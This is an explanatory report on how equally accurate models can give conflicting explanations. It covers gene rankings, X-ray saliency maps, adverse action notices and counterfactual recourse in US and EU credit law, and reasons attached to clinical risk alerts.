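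Developers rarely know the best penalty in advance, so they try a list of values called a *hyperparameter grid*. Some researchers then average the explanations of all the models on the grid and report the top genes. The study simulated 50 researchers doing this. Each trained 100 models, one for each combination of ten data splits and ten penalties, then averaged their explanations and reported the top 50 genes.

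The table shows how the results changed when the grid moved. *C* is the parameter that usually sets the penalty's strength, and a small *C* means a strong penalty. The last two columns cover the 11 genes that were reliably in the top 50 only at the strong-penalty end of the range and the four that were reliably there only at the weak-penalty end.

| Centre of the grid (*C*) | Strong-penalty genes reported | Weak-penalty genes reported |
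|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 100% |

The simulated researchers had the same data and methods, and their grids were equally wide. The models' average accuracy differed by only 0.06 percentage points between the first and last grids, so checking accuracy would not have revealed that the choice of grid mattered. The study computed these percentages with LIME, but SHAP values depended on the grid in much the same way.

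The effect could change which experiments get done. Suppose two researchers, one using the first grid and the other the last, set aside 25 genes that models across the whole range tend to rank highly, and each pick ten others for further study. On average, they would have only 2.4 picks in common.

Averaging also produced gene lists that didn't match any single model's. A typical report shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest model. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the list combined strong-penalty and weak-penalty genes more fully than any model they had trained. The researchers had tested each model's accuracy, but the averaged list didn't describe how any of them worked.

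The models were near-equivalent by the study's standard, which allows a difference of one percentage point in accuracy. That is generous for models that make so few errors, because it treats a model that is wrong 2.1% of the time as equivalent to one that is wrong 1.1% of the time. The actual gap of 0.21 points is about an eighth of all the errors, and strong penalties did better in 96 of the 100 splits, so a careful developer would have some reason to prefer them. Strong-penalty genes also tended to differ between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction across many tissue sources, while several weak-penalty genes changed direction from one source to another.

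For each split, the study also averaged the attributions over 200 test patients who were hard for a separate model to classify. The results therefore don't describe individual patients or typical ones.

On the same data, changing only the random seed had little effect on boosted trees, whose SHAP explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Neural networks with different seeds also mostly agreed, but in 95 of the 100 splits at least one pair had explanations that pointed in opposing directions. These pairs may not really disagree, because SHAP explained only one of the network's two raw scores. The network computes one score for "tumour" and one for "normal", and only the difference between them affects the prediction. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions for effectively the same reason and still have opposite attributions for the score that SHAP explained.

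The study also rebuilt a published workflow that predicts from 22,835 genes whether a tumour will resist radiation. It trained the model 20 times on different samples of the 915 tumours. On average, two of these models shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. The disagreement came from the models rather than from the choice of patients to explain. The overlap was just as low when the researchers explained two models on the same 40 patients, whereas explaining one model on two different groups of patients hardly changed its list.

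The AUROCs of these 20 models ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, so the models were not shown to be near-equivalent. Each was tested on a different group of 183 patients, so some of that range is due to chance, but the best model may really have been better than the worst. The result is still a warning about small samples with many features, because someone who trained the model once would have had no sign that retraining it would produce a mostly different gene list.

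### Saliency maps for chest X-rays

Explanations of image models look different because single pixels mean little to a doctor. A *saliency map* highlights the areas of a scan that most affected the model's prediction, usually as an overlay. The simplest kind measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the prediction. Others smooth the result or score whole regions of the image.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps stay the same when the network changes. The study is now mainly of historical interest because image models have changed a great deal since 2020. Apicella and colleagues (2026) also compared explanations from near-equivalent image networks, but they used small pictures of everyday objects and clothing instead of medical scans.

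Arun and colleagues trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in one set of chest X-rays and pneumonia in another. They trained one network design, InceptionV3, twice from different random starting values, and another, DenseNet121, once. They then made maps of the same X-rays with eight methods and compared the maps image by image, so this study does concern single cases.

They used the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. It is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no structural similarity. The table gives the average similarity for the most and least consistent of the eight methods.

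| Condition | Networks compared | AUROCs | Most consistent method | Least consistent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Two InceptionV3 | 0.889 and 0.907 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Collapsed lung | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.889 and 0.909 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pneumonia | Two InceptionV3 | 0.936 and 0.940 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Pneumonia | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.936 and 0.927 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

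The networks in each pair were within 0.02 of each other, so they were close to equivalent, especially for pneumonia. Changing the design usually altered the maps more than retraining the same design did. XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, was the most consistent method in every row.

The researchers treated 0.5 as the dividing line between similar and dissimilar maps, which is arbitrary. A better standard is the similarity between a single network's maps of randomly paired X-rays, which they also measured. For collapsed lungs, changing the network altered XRAI maps about as much as changing the patient did. Maps of the same X-ray from two networks had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.63 for maps of different X-rays from one network. With SmoothGrad, the least consistent method in that comparison, changing the network altered the maps more than changing the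 patient did, with similarities of 0.18 for the same X-ray and 0.31 for different ones. XRAI did better on pneumonia, with 0.84 for the same X-ray and 0.65 for different ones.

Two speckled maps that highlight the same part of the lung can still get a low similarity score, because the index is sensitive to fine texture. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the maps would lead a doctor to look in different places.

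High similarity can be misleading too. The researchers replaced all of a trained InceptionV3 network's learned values with random numbers, which made its predictions no better than chance. For collapsed lungs, the XRAI maps from before and after this change had a similarity of 0.81, higher than the 0.64 between two trained networks. XRAI's maps must therefore depend heavily on the X-ray and only partly on what the network has learned. A hospital that chose XRAI because its maps stayed similar across networks could get maps that reveal little about any of them.

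## What is at stake for refused borrowers, and what the law requires

A refused borrower can use the lender's reasons to correct a mistake in the records, to detect discrimination, or to decide what to change before applying again. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the US, mentions all three uses in its guidance on adverse action notices, the letters that give applicants these reasons (CFPB, 2024). A wrong reason or a change of model doesn't harm all three uses in the same way.

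Suppose a late payment in the applicant's file belongs to somebody else. If the model relied on payment history but the notice lists income as the reason, the applicant has no reason to check the entry that caused the refusal. Even an accurate notice can leave the mistake undiscovered. The income-only model from the earlier example ignores payment history, so its notice would rightly leave it out, and the late payment would stay in the file until another lender's model used it. An out-of-date reason does less harm here, because a false entry is worth correcting whichever model the lender now uses.

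Congress expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions in notices. This doesn't work if a lender can give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic such as race. Checking a notice also requires the model that made the decision, because an investigator who runs an old application through that model's replacement may get different reasons and wrongly conclude that the notice was false.

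Advice about what to change is the most likely to be made obsolete by a new model, because borrowers act on it months later. A borrower might spend a year raising their income, then be refused over their payment history because the lender has retrained its model.

### Advice that fails after retraining

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the applicant's record that would have reversed the decision. Many methods look for the smallest such change. In the earlier example, the applicant has an income of −2 and a payment history of −1.8, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below −1. The table shows the smallest change that would lead to approval under each of three models separately, then the smallest that would lead to approval under all three at once. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new records, in standard deviations.

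| Smallest change for | New record (income, payment history) | Cost | Income-only score | History-only score | Equal-weights score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income-only model | (−1, −1.8) | 1.00 | −1.0, accept | −1.8, refuse | −1.4, refuse |
| History-only model | (−2, −1) | 0.80 | −2.0, refuse | −1.0, accept | −1.5, refuse |
| Equal-weights model | (−1.1, −0.9) | 1.27 | −1.1, refuse | −0.9, accept | −1.0, accept |
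| All three | (−1, −1) | 1.28 | −1.0, accept | −1.0, accept | −1.0, accept |

A lender with the income-only model would tell the applicant to raise their income by 1. If retraining then produces the history-only model, the applicant scores −1.8, the same as that model would have given them before they raised their income. Under the model with weights of (1.2, −0.2), the smallest change that would reverse the refusal is stranger, because it combines raising income by 0.84 with letting payment history get worse by 0.14.

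The first piece of advice fails because it moves the applicant into a region with little data, where equally accurate models can disagree. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, only about 1% of people have a gap of 0.8 or more between income and payment history. Someone at (−1, −1) is much more typical, and the models agree about typical borrowers.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found a similar pattern in real data. They compared methods that look only for the smallest change with methods that also require the new record to resemble those of real people. Realistic changes were more likely to work under a different model too, but they were larger than the smallest changes that worked under the original one. In theory, given a perfect description of the data, the realistic change is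 less than twice as large as the smallest one.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how much people must change, on average, to satisfy two models at once. The bound depends on the errors each model makes among the people it refuses, and on how much the two models' scores differ for people refused by at least one of them. It doesn't depend directly on overall accuracy, so satisfying two equally accurate models can still require large changes.

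*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how much harder recourse becomes when there are many models. Each person has a budget δ, the furthest they can move from their current record *x*₀. The goal is to find the affordable change that does best under the least favourable model in a set *H*:

$$\min_{x:\;c(x_0,x)\le\delta}\;\max_{h\in H}\;\ell\bigl(h(x),1\bigr)$$

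Here *c* is the cost of the change, and the loss ℓ falls as the model's predicted probability of a good outcome, *h(x)*, rises. Jabbari treats this as a game played over many rounds. In each round, the algorithm finds the best change within the cost limit for the current weighting of the models. It then gives more weight to the models for which the loss after this change is highest.

On German credit data, with 24 linear models and changes limited to two standard deviations, a person had a 92.5% chance on average of being able to satisfy any one model. Only 64.4% of people could satisfy every model even with a different change for each, and 57.2% could satisfy all 24 with a single change. Most of the drop therefore came from people who couldn't satisfy one or more of the models within the limit, and the need for a single change accounted for the other 7.2 points. The algorithm succeeded for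 57.1% of people, almost the maximum possible, and for 99.7% when the limit was five standard deviations. Borrowers who can make large changes can mostly avoid the problem, but probably few refused borrowers can make them.

A borrower can't usually know which model the lender will use next, so Jabbari also tested the recommended changes on 50 new models. For linear models on the same data with the smaller budget, success fell from 57% to 35.5%. For 12 neural networks and a budget of three, it fell from 94% to 20%. A rival method, which sought the smallest change acceptable to all 12 networks, also started at 94%, but none of its changes satisfied all the new models. The smallest change is only just enough for the last model to accept it, so it leaves no margin. The record (−1, −1) in the table has the same weakness, since a slightly stricter model would refuse it.

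These figures overstate the risk to a borrower who reapplies to one lender. A change counted as a success only if all 50 new models accepted it, but the borrower needs only one to accept it. The new neural networks also used different subsets of the features, which probably made them more varied than a lender's successive models would be. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) is closer to the borrower's situation because it concentrates on the models that are more likely to occur.

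The burden can also be uneven. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with 24 linear models, the algorithm's success rate differed between people under 40 and those 40 or over by 36.7 percentage points at a budget of five and 19.6 points at a budget of ten. Such gaps were generally smaller when people had to satisfy only one model at a time, although many of the estimates were imprecise.

### What US law requires

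The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to explain refusals, and Regulation B sets out how. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific and the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send the notice, which must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

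The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, has more detailed rules for lenders that use a scoring system:

- The reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored.
- The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.
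- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".
- The notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

The last rule can hide a disagreement between models. One model might penalise an applicant for having moved in too recently and another for having stayed too long, but both notices could list "length of residence" as the reason. The applicant would not learn whether a longer or shorter residence would help, or that the models disagreed.

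The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. One acceptable method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for about a third of applicants. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send the same person different reasons and both comply.

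Some applicants already receive reasons from two models. If a lender used a credit score to refuse someone, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. These factors explain the score, which may come from a credit bureau's model, and the lender must also give its own reasons for the refusal. Under the commentary, disclosing the key factors doesn't satisfy that second duty.

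### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendments

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender must give the specific reasons for a refusal even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. Circular 2023-03 told lenders not to tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if it wasn't the real reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply.

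The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew together, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the bureau didn't dispute the content of any of the documents in its notice.

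The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies even though the bureau has withdrawn its guidance on what the duty means for complex models. The loss of that guidance matters most for grouped reasons. Grouping related features seems to make reasons more stable when the model changes, but it also makes them vaguer. Under the 2023 circular, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" was probably too vague a reason. Lenders now have less help in judging how broad a group can be and still be specific. Regulation B still contains an example that the circular borrowed, in which a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

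The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the rules on notices, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 analysis of what makes a notice accurate. The main rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It covers disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

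The amendment does affect what an applicant can do with a notice. Regulation B used to recognise *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group even if the lender doesn't intend it. It now states that the Act doesn't cover such cases. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A notice that lists "length of residence" as a reason is poor evidence of intent, even if that factor harms one group far more than another. Fair-housing groups and other plaintiffs have challenged the amendment in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the written arguments will run until 12 January 2027.

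In a separate May 2026 rule on small-business lending (*12 CFR Part 1002*), the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data these lenders must report. Business applicants keep their own rights to be given reasons, but regulators will have less data for comparing reasons across lenders.

### What EU law requires

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce that decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company must do.

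The Court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

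The Court also suggested telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation describes only the past decision. The lender can correctly tell the applicant in the table that an income of −1 would have been enough under the income-only model. That remains true after the lender switches to the history-only model, but it is no longer useful as advice.

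Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. When a decision rests on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affects a person, that person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so in credit it may matter most when an employee considers the model's score and then makes the decision.

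The date from which borrowers can use Article 86 is less clear. The original Act set 2 August 2026 for most of its provisions, including this one. An amending regulation then postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so a borrower could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that no credit model has that status until the postponed rules take effect. December 2027 is the safer date to plan for, and until then the GDPR gives borrowers a more certain legal basis.

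### Do other models' reasons matter?

US and EU law both require explanations based on the model that made the decision. In the US, the reasons must relate to factors "actually scored", and in the EU, the explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied". So other models' reasons seem irrelevant, and they could also mislead. If the income-only model refuses an applicant and the notice also includes the history-only model's reasons, the applicant might spend months repairing a payment history that had no effect on the decision. A lender could even hide the real reason among hypothetical ones.

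This objection is right about the notice. When several lenders refuse an application that came through a third party, Regulation B allows one notice to contain several lists of reasons, provided it shows which lender each list belongs to. But every lender on that notice refused the applicant, whereas a model that the lender never used had no part in the decision.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that the deployed model only partly settles what the reasons are, contrary to what the objection assumes. An explanation is faithful if what it says about the model is true, but a list of factors might mean that the decision depended on them or that they would have been enough to produce it. Whoever checks the list must also choose which alternative records to compare with the applicant's and how to combine the results.

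The purpose of a notice helps with some of these choices. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the paper argues for comparing the applicant with someone close to the standard for approval. The commentary's example of people who only just passed supports this. The Wells Fargo method of Nair and colleagues allows such a comparison, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile for every feature.

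It is harder to decide what to do about factors that act together. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log odds of default, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log odds from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
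| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Listing all four factors would avoid the problem here, but real models usually have far more.

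Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty of 4 applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing. This method would give both factors a value of 0, while Shapley values would give each 2. The regulation doesn't specify which ranking to use, so a lender has to justify its choice by the purpose of the notice.

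More than one list of reasons can therefore be defensible for the same deployed model. Every reason on each list must still be true of that model, so this does not justify including reasons from other models.

Other models matter more for the borrower's next application, which a different model may decide. They can show whether advice is likely to still work then. In the table of changes above, raising income alone is enough for only one of the three models, while raising both features is enough for all of them. US law doesn't require lenders to check this, since a notice need not say what to change. But a lender that does give advice can't tell from the deployed model alone whether it is likely to work under a different one.

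The objection also takes the lender's choice of model for granted. A lender that chooses a model because of the reasons it produces, as in the earlier example, still complies with the rule on factors actually scored. An auditor could detect this by comparing the deployed model with the alternatives the lender rejected.

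## What is at stake for patients and clinicians

Clinicians use a model's reasons to decide what to examine next. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient recovering from surgery has a 30% risk of dying, compared with 7% for the average patient. The patient is breathing 26 times a minute, which is fast, and has a low count of platelets, the blood cells that start clotting. The model gives respiratory rate as the main reason for its prediction. A near-equivalent model would also have predicted 30% but given platelet count as the main reason. The Brazilian covid-19 study found tentative evidence that models differ on these same two features.

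A doctor who reads "respiratory rate" will probably start with the lungs and order a chest X-ray. One who reads "platelet count" may check for bleeding and review the patient's drugs, since some drugs lower platelets. But the patient may have an infected wound, and a serious infection can cause both signs. Each model has then used a real sign of the illness, though neither reason leads the doctor straight to the wound.

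When a model gives a reason for an alert, a doctor could go wrong by mistaking that reason for the cause of the illness, looking for the problem in the wrong place, or using the reason to decide whether to believe the alert.

### Treating a reason as a cause

A platelet transfusion would raise the patient's count and probably lower the predicted risk, but it wouldn't treat the infection. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how attributions can mislead treatment decisions. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained boosted trees that diagnosed kidney disease with an AUROC of 0.80. The most important feature was whether the patient took insulin, although insulin had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both insulin use and kidney disease, but the model had no record of diabetes. Stopping the insulin would have harmed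 patients without protecting their kidneys.

The model also treated old age as lowering the risk, although age raised it in the simulation. This happened because all the patients were in hospital, where older people go for many reasons, so a younger patient was more likely to be there because of kidney disease. The pattern was real among hospital patients, and a doctor who rejected the model because of it would have lost useful predictions.

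Comparing near-equivalent models would not have exposed the mistake about insulin. Any accurate model with these features would probably have relied on insulin, so the models could all have given the same reason, one that was useless for treatment.

### Looking in the wrong place, or doubting a correct alert

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, and asked them about conflicting reasons for an alert. In one scenario, two explanation methods each listed three main factors behind a correct alert. The first method's leading factor matched the vital sign that set off the hospital's alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. A clinician who followed the second list could have checked the wrong things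 first.

The participants were mostly untroubled by the disagreement, provided the alert was accurate. Twelve saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient and weigh other information. Ganesh and colleagues warn that conflicting attributions can confuse clinicians, but only three participants raised concerns about confusion from ambiguous factors.

These interviews are only indirect evidence about differences between models, because they varied the explanation method while keeping the same model. Both scenarios also contained correct alerts, whereas a clinician on a ward doesn't know whether an alert is correct.

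Twelve participants also said they trust a tool more when it fits their own thinking. A doctor who already suspects a lung problem may therefore believe the alert about respiratory rate and doubt the one about platelets, although both models are equally accurate. A familiar reason could also make a false alarm more convincing. One junior doctor said such tools become "bargaining chips" when a clinical team disagrees. The hospital's choice of model might then affect which side of the argument the tool supports.

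### Experiments on accuracy and reliance

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known experiment, a 2023 trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the trial, 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

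| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about two of the points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Yet some explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations to argue that they can be counterproductive, but omits the larger fall without them. The trial shows that explanations didn't fix the problem, but it doesn't show that they made it worse. Clinicians who overlook an irrelevant reason are also unlikely to notice that a plausible one depends on the choice of model.

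A more encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. They worked either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

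Part of that advantage may come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. A regression that adjusted for this difference still showed a benefit from the reasoning. The benefit was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format. But that comparison leaves out many of the cases where help mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether better diagnoses explain the whole advantage.

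Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses 30% of the time. Those who saw the list followed its wrong first choice in 63% of cases where the explanation was correct and 80% where it was not. Overall, radiologists were about as likely to follow the advice whether or not the explanation was correct.

Other experiments have had equally mixed results. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to perform worse when the AI was wrong. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

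Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians read SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments and all 30 preferred to have them, but the study didn't measure their decisions. In an earlier experiment on prescribing for sepsis, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful were no more likely to follow the AI's advice.

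No trial appears to have compared the effects of showing clinicians explanations from different, nearly equivalent models. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review compared ways of explaining individual predictions and found no difference in performance, but that is too little evidence to show that changing the reasons is harmless. Researchers could test this directly by giving clinicians the same alert, randomly showing them one model's reasons or the other's, and recording which tests they order and how soon they find the problem.

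### When the predicted risk changes too

So far, both models have given the patient a 30% risk. But models with similar accuracy can also disagree about the risk itself, especially when their developers had little data.

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used records of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression with eight features, then refitted it on 500 random resamples of the data. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.20, the refitted models predicted between 0.15 and 0.25. When they repeated this with only 500 patients, the range for such a patient was about 0 to 0.8. The AUROC varied little, with 95% of the models between 0.77 and 0.82.

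This also makes the reasons less stable, because attributions always add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average. If the average is 0.07, they total 0.08 under a model that predicts 0.15 and 0.18 under one that predicts 0.25, so the total can more than double even within the range from the full dataset. With the smaller dataset, some models would raise no alert, and the clinician would have no reasons to read.

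A patient's predicted risk can change even when the training data stays the same. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each model 100 times, changing either the training data or only the random seed. For simulated patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the table shows the average width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks.

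| Model | New data, 500 patients | New seed, 500 patients | New data, 5,000 patients | New seed, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no random training steps | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random training steps | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

Miller and Blume conclude that the seed can matter as much as new data for neural networks. In these simulations it mattered less than new data, particularly with 500 patients. They also recommend simpler models when accuracy is similar, but the training method appears to matter too. In the table's results for 5,000 patients, changing the seed moved the predictions of a logistic regression trained with random steps slightly more than those of the neural network.

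Miller and Blume measure the effect on decisions with the *flip rate*, the share of pairs of models that put a patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If 90 of 100 models raise an alert for a patient and ten do not, the flip rate is 18%. On the same heart attack data that Riley and colleagues used, the neural network's predictions varied more than those of logistic regression. Much of the variation was among patients far above the 7% threshold, so it often didn't change the decision. It could still change how urgently a doctor responds, since a 50% risk of death is more alarming than a 30% risk.

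*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that, even when their treatment stays the same, patients can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. That claim seems too strong when only the reasons differ, because two doctors can also recommend the same operation for different reasons. The argument is more convincing when the predicted risk changes. A patient who agrees to an operation because of a 20% risk would want to know that a similar model might have predicted 2% or 70%.

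### When a language model writes the explanation

Some developers use language models to turn attributions into a paragraph that a clinician can read quickly. For our patient, the paragraph might say that fast breathing and a low platelet count suggest a serious infection. That reasoning would make medical sense, but it would be a false account of the model's prediction if the model had ignored platelets.

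Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, compared such text with SHAP values. They gave a small language model each patient's data and predicted risk of death, but not the SHAP values. Across 14 patients, the average overlap between the factors in the text and the top three SHAP features was 0.17, where sharing one of three features gives 0.2. Half the cases had no overlap. A version that worked in four steps and consulted clinical guidelines scored much higher for use of guidelines, but its overlap with SHAP was only 0.08.

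The sample is tiny, and a stronger language model might guess better which features mattered. But it would still be guessing, because it would receive identical instructions for any two mortality models that gave a patient the same risk. Its text therefore could not reflect any difference between their attributions.

Giving the language model the SHAP values would help, but the text would still describe only one model. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written from SHAP values increased their trust in a heart-rhythm model. The reports would not show whether an equally accurate model had different reasons. Clinical wording can also make advice more persuasive. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation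 than with SHAP values or no explanation. Higher acceptance is good only if the advice is right. In *Authors' Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that emotionally adapted wording could make wrong advice harder to reject.

An explanation tool can offer the convenience of chat without letting the language model rewrite the attributions. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tests an assistant in which the language model only chooses which analysis to run. The assistant then displays the results in fixed templates, without passing them to the language model. This prevents invented reasons, but it doesn't address differences between the reasons that equally accurate models give, because the assistant explains only one model.

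### What medical-device rules require

US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. Software that doesn't meet this condition can still reach hospitals, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device.

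Our alert probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. According to the training provider CITI Program, the FDA's view is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally doesn't qualify, because clinicians lack the time to review its basis. The FDA recommends that developers seeking the exemption describe the software's inputs, development data, validation results and known limitations, as well as the patient-specific factors behind an output. A developer could supply all of this for one model without checking whether an equally accurate one would give different factors.

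The EU's AI Act treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them be able to disregard the output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties don't apply to medical devices yet, and neither article mentions comparing near-equivalent models. The right to an explanation in Article 86, which may help refused borrowers, covers some systems for emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

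### Is an accurate alert enough?

Many clinicians would say that an alert's reasons matter little if studies have shown that the alert is accurate. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives doctors seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool. They cover matters such as validation, errors and accountability, but none is about attributions. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, takes the opposing view that a surgeon can't reasonably act on a risk estimate that nobody can examine.

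The reply is convincing when every alert leads to the same response. If the ward's rule is to examine the whole patient, the doctor does the same examination whichever model raised the alert, and has a good chance of finding the infected wound. Accuracy then matters far more than the reason on the screen, although accuracy averaged over thousands of patients doesn't guarantee a stable risk estimate for this one.

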